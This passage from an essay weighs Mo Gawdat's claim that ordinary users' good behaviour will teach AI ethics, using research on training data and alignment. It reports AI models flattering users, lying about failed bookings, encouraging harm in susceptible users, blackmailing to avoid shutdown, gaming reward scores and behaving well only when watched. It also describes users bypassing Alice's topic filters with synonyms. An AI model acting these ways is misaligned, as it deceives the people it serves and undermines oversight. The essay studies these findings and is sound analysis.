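Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape human control depends on a general intelligence that can think about anything, presumably including its own goals. The orthogonality thesis depends on a narrower kind that only serves the goals it already has. This is a serious criticism of the argument that superintelligence will be dangerous, but it doesn't show that superintelligence will be kind. A machine able to question its goals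 still has to judge them by some standard, and Gawdat's thesis depends on every sufficiently clever machine arriving at roughly the same standard.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and does not predict which ones developers will build, so it is compatible with a superintelligence that keeps the good values it was trained to have. In that respect it suits Gawdat's case for parenting better than his own curve does, since parents have more to do if greater intelligence doesn't lead to ethics by itself.

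### The dilemma

In the Pan Macmillan article, Gawdat quotes his former wife, Nibal, who said she had no right to make their children into what she wanted and was there to help them become who they were always meant to be. This view of parenting is consistent with the curve, though the advice depends on the child having a good nature to grow into.

If a mature AI will find the right ethics by itself, its upbringing matters only for the dangerous period before it matures. That period could still be decisive, because a machine might do irreversible harm during it. But people would then only need to get through a limited number of years, and restraint or delay might work as well as love. Gawdat rules out restraint for machines far smarter than people, but machines in this period would not yet be that smart.

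If a mature AI will not find the right ethics by itself, the values it was raised with have to last even after it becomes far more intelligent than any human. Byrnes doubts that early lessons would last in an AI that kept learning. He compares it to a child who moves to a distant city and gradually adopts whatever beliefs and habits suit life there. He allows that an AI might instead modify itself to make its early values permanent, but that would preserve bad lessons, such as those from the 30,000 replies, as well as good ones.

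## Does the behaviour of ordinary people shape today's AI models?

Gawdat's fifth and sixth premises are about existing systems as well as future ones. He thinks that once a system is released, only the data people supply can influence it, and that one or two per cent of people behaving well could change what it concludes about humanity. His examples of machines that learned bad behaviour from human data are Tay, Alice and Norman.

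### Tay, Alice and Norman

Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Its developers had used filtered public data and lines written by staff, including improvisational comedians, to prepare it. Users then organised a campaign to feed it racist and sexist messages, and exploited a feature that made it repeat whatever they told it. Within a day Tay was praising Hitler. This is Gawdat's best case, because the public supplied the material after release. But those users were a small group trying to corrupt the bot, some of the worst tweets simply repeated their words, and Microsoft had chosen to let strangers' messages affect its replies. Microsoft also controlled whether Tay stayed online, and shut it down after about 16 hours.

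The Russian company Yandex launched its voice assistant Alice in October 2017. It had trained Alice on a large body of text and blocked some sensitive topics. Users got round the blocks with synonyms and drew out replies that approved of wife-beating and of shooting "enemies of the people". Their questions only exposed what Alice had already learned from text that other people had written and Yandex had chosen.

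In 2018, Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan at the MIT Media Lab trained Norman, a network that writes captions for images, on captions from a Reddit forum about gruesome deaths. They then showed it inkblots. Norman described a man being electrocuted in an inkblot that an ordinary captioning network described as birds on a branch. The researchers had chosen the captions to show that biased data gives biased results. Norman had learned only captions about death and could produce no other kind, so its answers don't show that it had formed a view of humanity.

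### Public text

A person's behaviour can affect a current language model through public posts used in pretraining, chats that companies keep for training, and ratings that companies turn into rewards.

Public posts are the closest match to what Gawdat describes. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company trains on public web pages, forums, blogs and posts. It first filters out hate speech, adult content and spam, which would probably remove many of the 30,000 hateful replies to Donald Trump that Gawdat imagines a machine reading. It also adds licensed material, contributions from human trainers and, increasingly, text that its own models generate. A forum's owner can block OpenAI's web crawler, which keeps out posts whether they are kind or cruel.

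Suppose that 30 of every 100 posts are hostile. If 2 of those become kind, a model that simply imitates the mixture will be hostile 28 per cent of the time instead of 30. This is a generous reading of Gawdat's estimate, because it assumes that everyone who reformed had been hostile before. If 2 per cent of all posters reform, regardless of how they behaved earlier, the number of hostile posts falls on average by only 0.6, to 29.4. If a developer instead filters out 20 of the original 30 hostile posts, 10 remain among 80, or 12.5 per cent. The filter lowers the rate by 17.5 percentage points, nearly nine times as much as the two reformed posts do.

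An AI model trained on both civil and vicious forums can continue a conversation in either style, depending on the context. The share of kind writing in the training data therefore matters less than which style the developer trains the model to use.

### Chats kept for training

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 privacy policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on their customers' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception until it announced a change in August 2025. The evidence for Amazon was a notice inside the chatbot, because its written policies did not mention the subject. Companies usually exclude business customers' chats.

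The position in late 2026 is similar. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that even after a user opts out, rating a reply can make the whole conversation available for training. Google uses chats when the Keep Activity setting is on. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lets users choose whether their chats are used for training and allows the company to keep permitted chats for five years.

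A "please" or "thank you" typed to a chatbot may therefore end up in a training set. It is harder to know what a model learns from it, since the companies publish little about how they use the chats. Post-training generally teaches a model how to reply to a user's message, so it does not directly teach the model to copy the user's manners. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes human reviewers who judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. The model is then learning how to reply from the reviewer rather than the user, and users who opt out for privacy do not contribute even their messages.

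Chats can also affect a system without any training. King and colleagues found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered chatbots that carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. As with Gawdat's Instagram feed, this changes what one person receives without changing the underlying model.

### Ratings as rewards

Users influence models more directly through ratings, which can go wrong even when nobody behaves badly. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main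 reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The small number of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The product had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Most people, including decent ones, enjoy agreement, so a reward based on what they enjoy will teach a model to agree with them.

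Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced worse behaviour in simulation. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had trained to be safe. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when simulated users wanted that encouragement and rewarded it.

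In a further experiment, only some of the therapy users were susceptible, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when susceptible users made up just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety training improved scores on safety tests but had little effect on the behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped somewhat more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

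Here 2 per cent of users clearly changed the model's behaviour, but only towards themselves, so the result supports Gawdat less than it first appears to. If a courteous 2 per cent rewarded courtesy and the model could tell who they were, the same process might make it courteous only to them. Gawdat's thesis requires their example to improve how the model treats everybody.

Later work has found other behaviour that depends on context in this way. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models misbehaved only when the prompt resembled their training. Mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, hid the problem from general tests without removing it.

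### When a small amount of data does more

A model that simply imitates its data reproduces the proportions in it, but training can produce behaviour far from those proportions. A small set of examples can have a large effect if the rest leave the relevant choice open. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave models the fictional job of choosing ships for trade runs. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, mixed with ordinary text. Then they added 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

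Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13 per cent. These 164 had such a large effect because the other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well. Gawdat's kind minority lacks that advantage, because hostile posts are evidence in the opposite direction. Baines and colleagues also found that the altered model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, even though it acted on other values.

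Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on other tasks. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not to mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). For the later GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50 per cent. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

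Training on bad financial advice has a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), it raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers to general questions from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Knowingly Wrong* reports one explanation, from Soligo and colleagues, that training can make a model broadly bad more easily than it can make it bad at a single task.

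These results support Gawdat's general idea that behaviour in one area can teach a machine something like a character. But they count against his remedy, because in each case researchers picked the examples and trained the model on them directly. A few thousand examples used this way influence a model much more than the same number scattered across the internet.

### Stories about people and stories about machines

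The best evidence that pretraining text shapes a model's later conduct comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained each version on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They then presented scenarios in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and asked each version to choose between a good action and a bad one.

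| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, main questions | Bad choices, questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra documents on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents dealt with the same situations as the main questions. The right-hand column matters more because it covers situations the documents were not written for, and good examples helped there too. The benefit remained after post-training. When Tice and colleagues told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. However, the models were only choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving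 well over a long task.

The 1 per cent that made a great difference here matches Gawdat's own figure, but it was 1 per cent of the training text. It consisted of millions of documents about how AIs behave, which AI models had written for the purpose. All four versions were trained on roughly the same mixture of human kindness and cruelty, so the experiment found a large effect without any change in human behaviour, and it didn't test whether better behaviour would help. On this evidence, someone who wants to improve AI by writing online would do better to publish a story about a trustworthy machine than to be polite to a stranger, though a developer can generate millions of such stories.

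Anthropic has done similar work with Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had not covered such situations, so the model relied on expectations from its pretraining text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's intended values cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

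Another of their experiments comes closer to Gawdat's claim. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Claude then behaved better when it was tempted itself, even though the dilemmas in the training were people's. These conversations totalled only 3 million tokens, but they worked as well as a set 28 times larger that showed an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests. So a model can apply lessons about human ethics to itself. But Claude wrote these conversations, and then rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles. Without that rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 times higher. The model therefore learned from a considered account of what people should do, and not from their actual behaviour, which is where Gawdat expects AI to learn its ethics.

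It is unclear how well such lessons hold. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through further training by trial and error. Baines and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they used that kind of training, and concluded that the public evidence doesn't show that the method can solve the central difficulties of alignment. They worked from published descriptions of the method, and the companies may have better versions.

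### The developers as parents

The principles that Claude's answers had to fit come from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026. It sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and describes itself as crucial to Claude's training. It relies more on explaining principles than on rigid rules, though it includes some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to generate training material and to rank Claude's possible responses.

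Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, has compared the task to discovering that your six-year-old is a genius who will see through any dishonesty. This is closer than Gawdat's version to the Kents raising Superman, because a small group teaches the AI deliberately. The public can read the constitution but has no vote on it.

Developers also keep their influence after release, at least over models that run on their own computers. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions within three days of the update that made it flatter users, and then restored the previous version. It had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Gawdat's fifth premise fits downloadable models such as Llama much better, because Meta cannot recall the copies. But whoever retrains a copy then controls it, so the general public gains very little influence.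 The experiments with bad financial advice show how much one person could change by retraining a model.

Developers may have this influence but fail to use it well. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training language models on people's ratings, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and warned of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton called such training a temporary fix because it rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping anyone, and models are learning to game the scoring. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, adds Christiano's observation that models can recognise a test and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want. Gawdat asks people to set a good example for the AI observing them, but Christiano worries that a model may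 behave well because it is being observed.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026) from the same month, he said that better scoring should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Kinder users would not remove this difficulty, because a model scored by kind people may still learn only how to score well.
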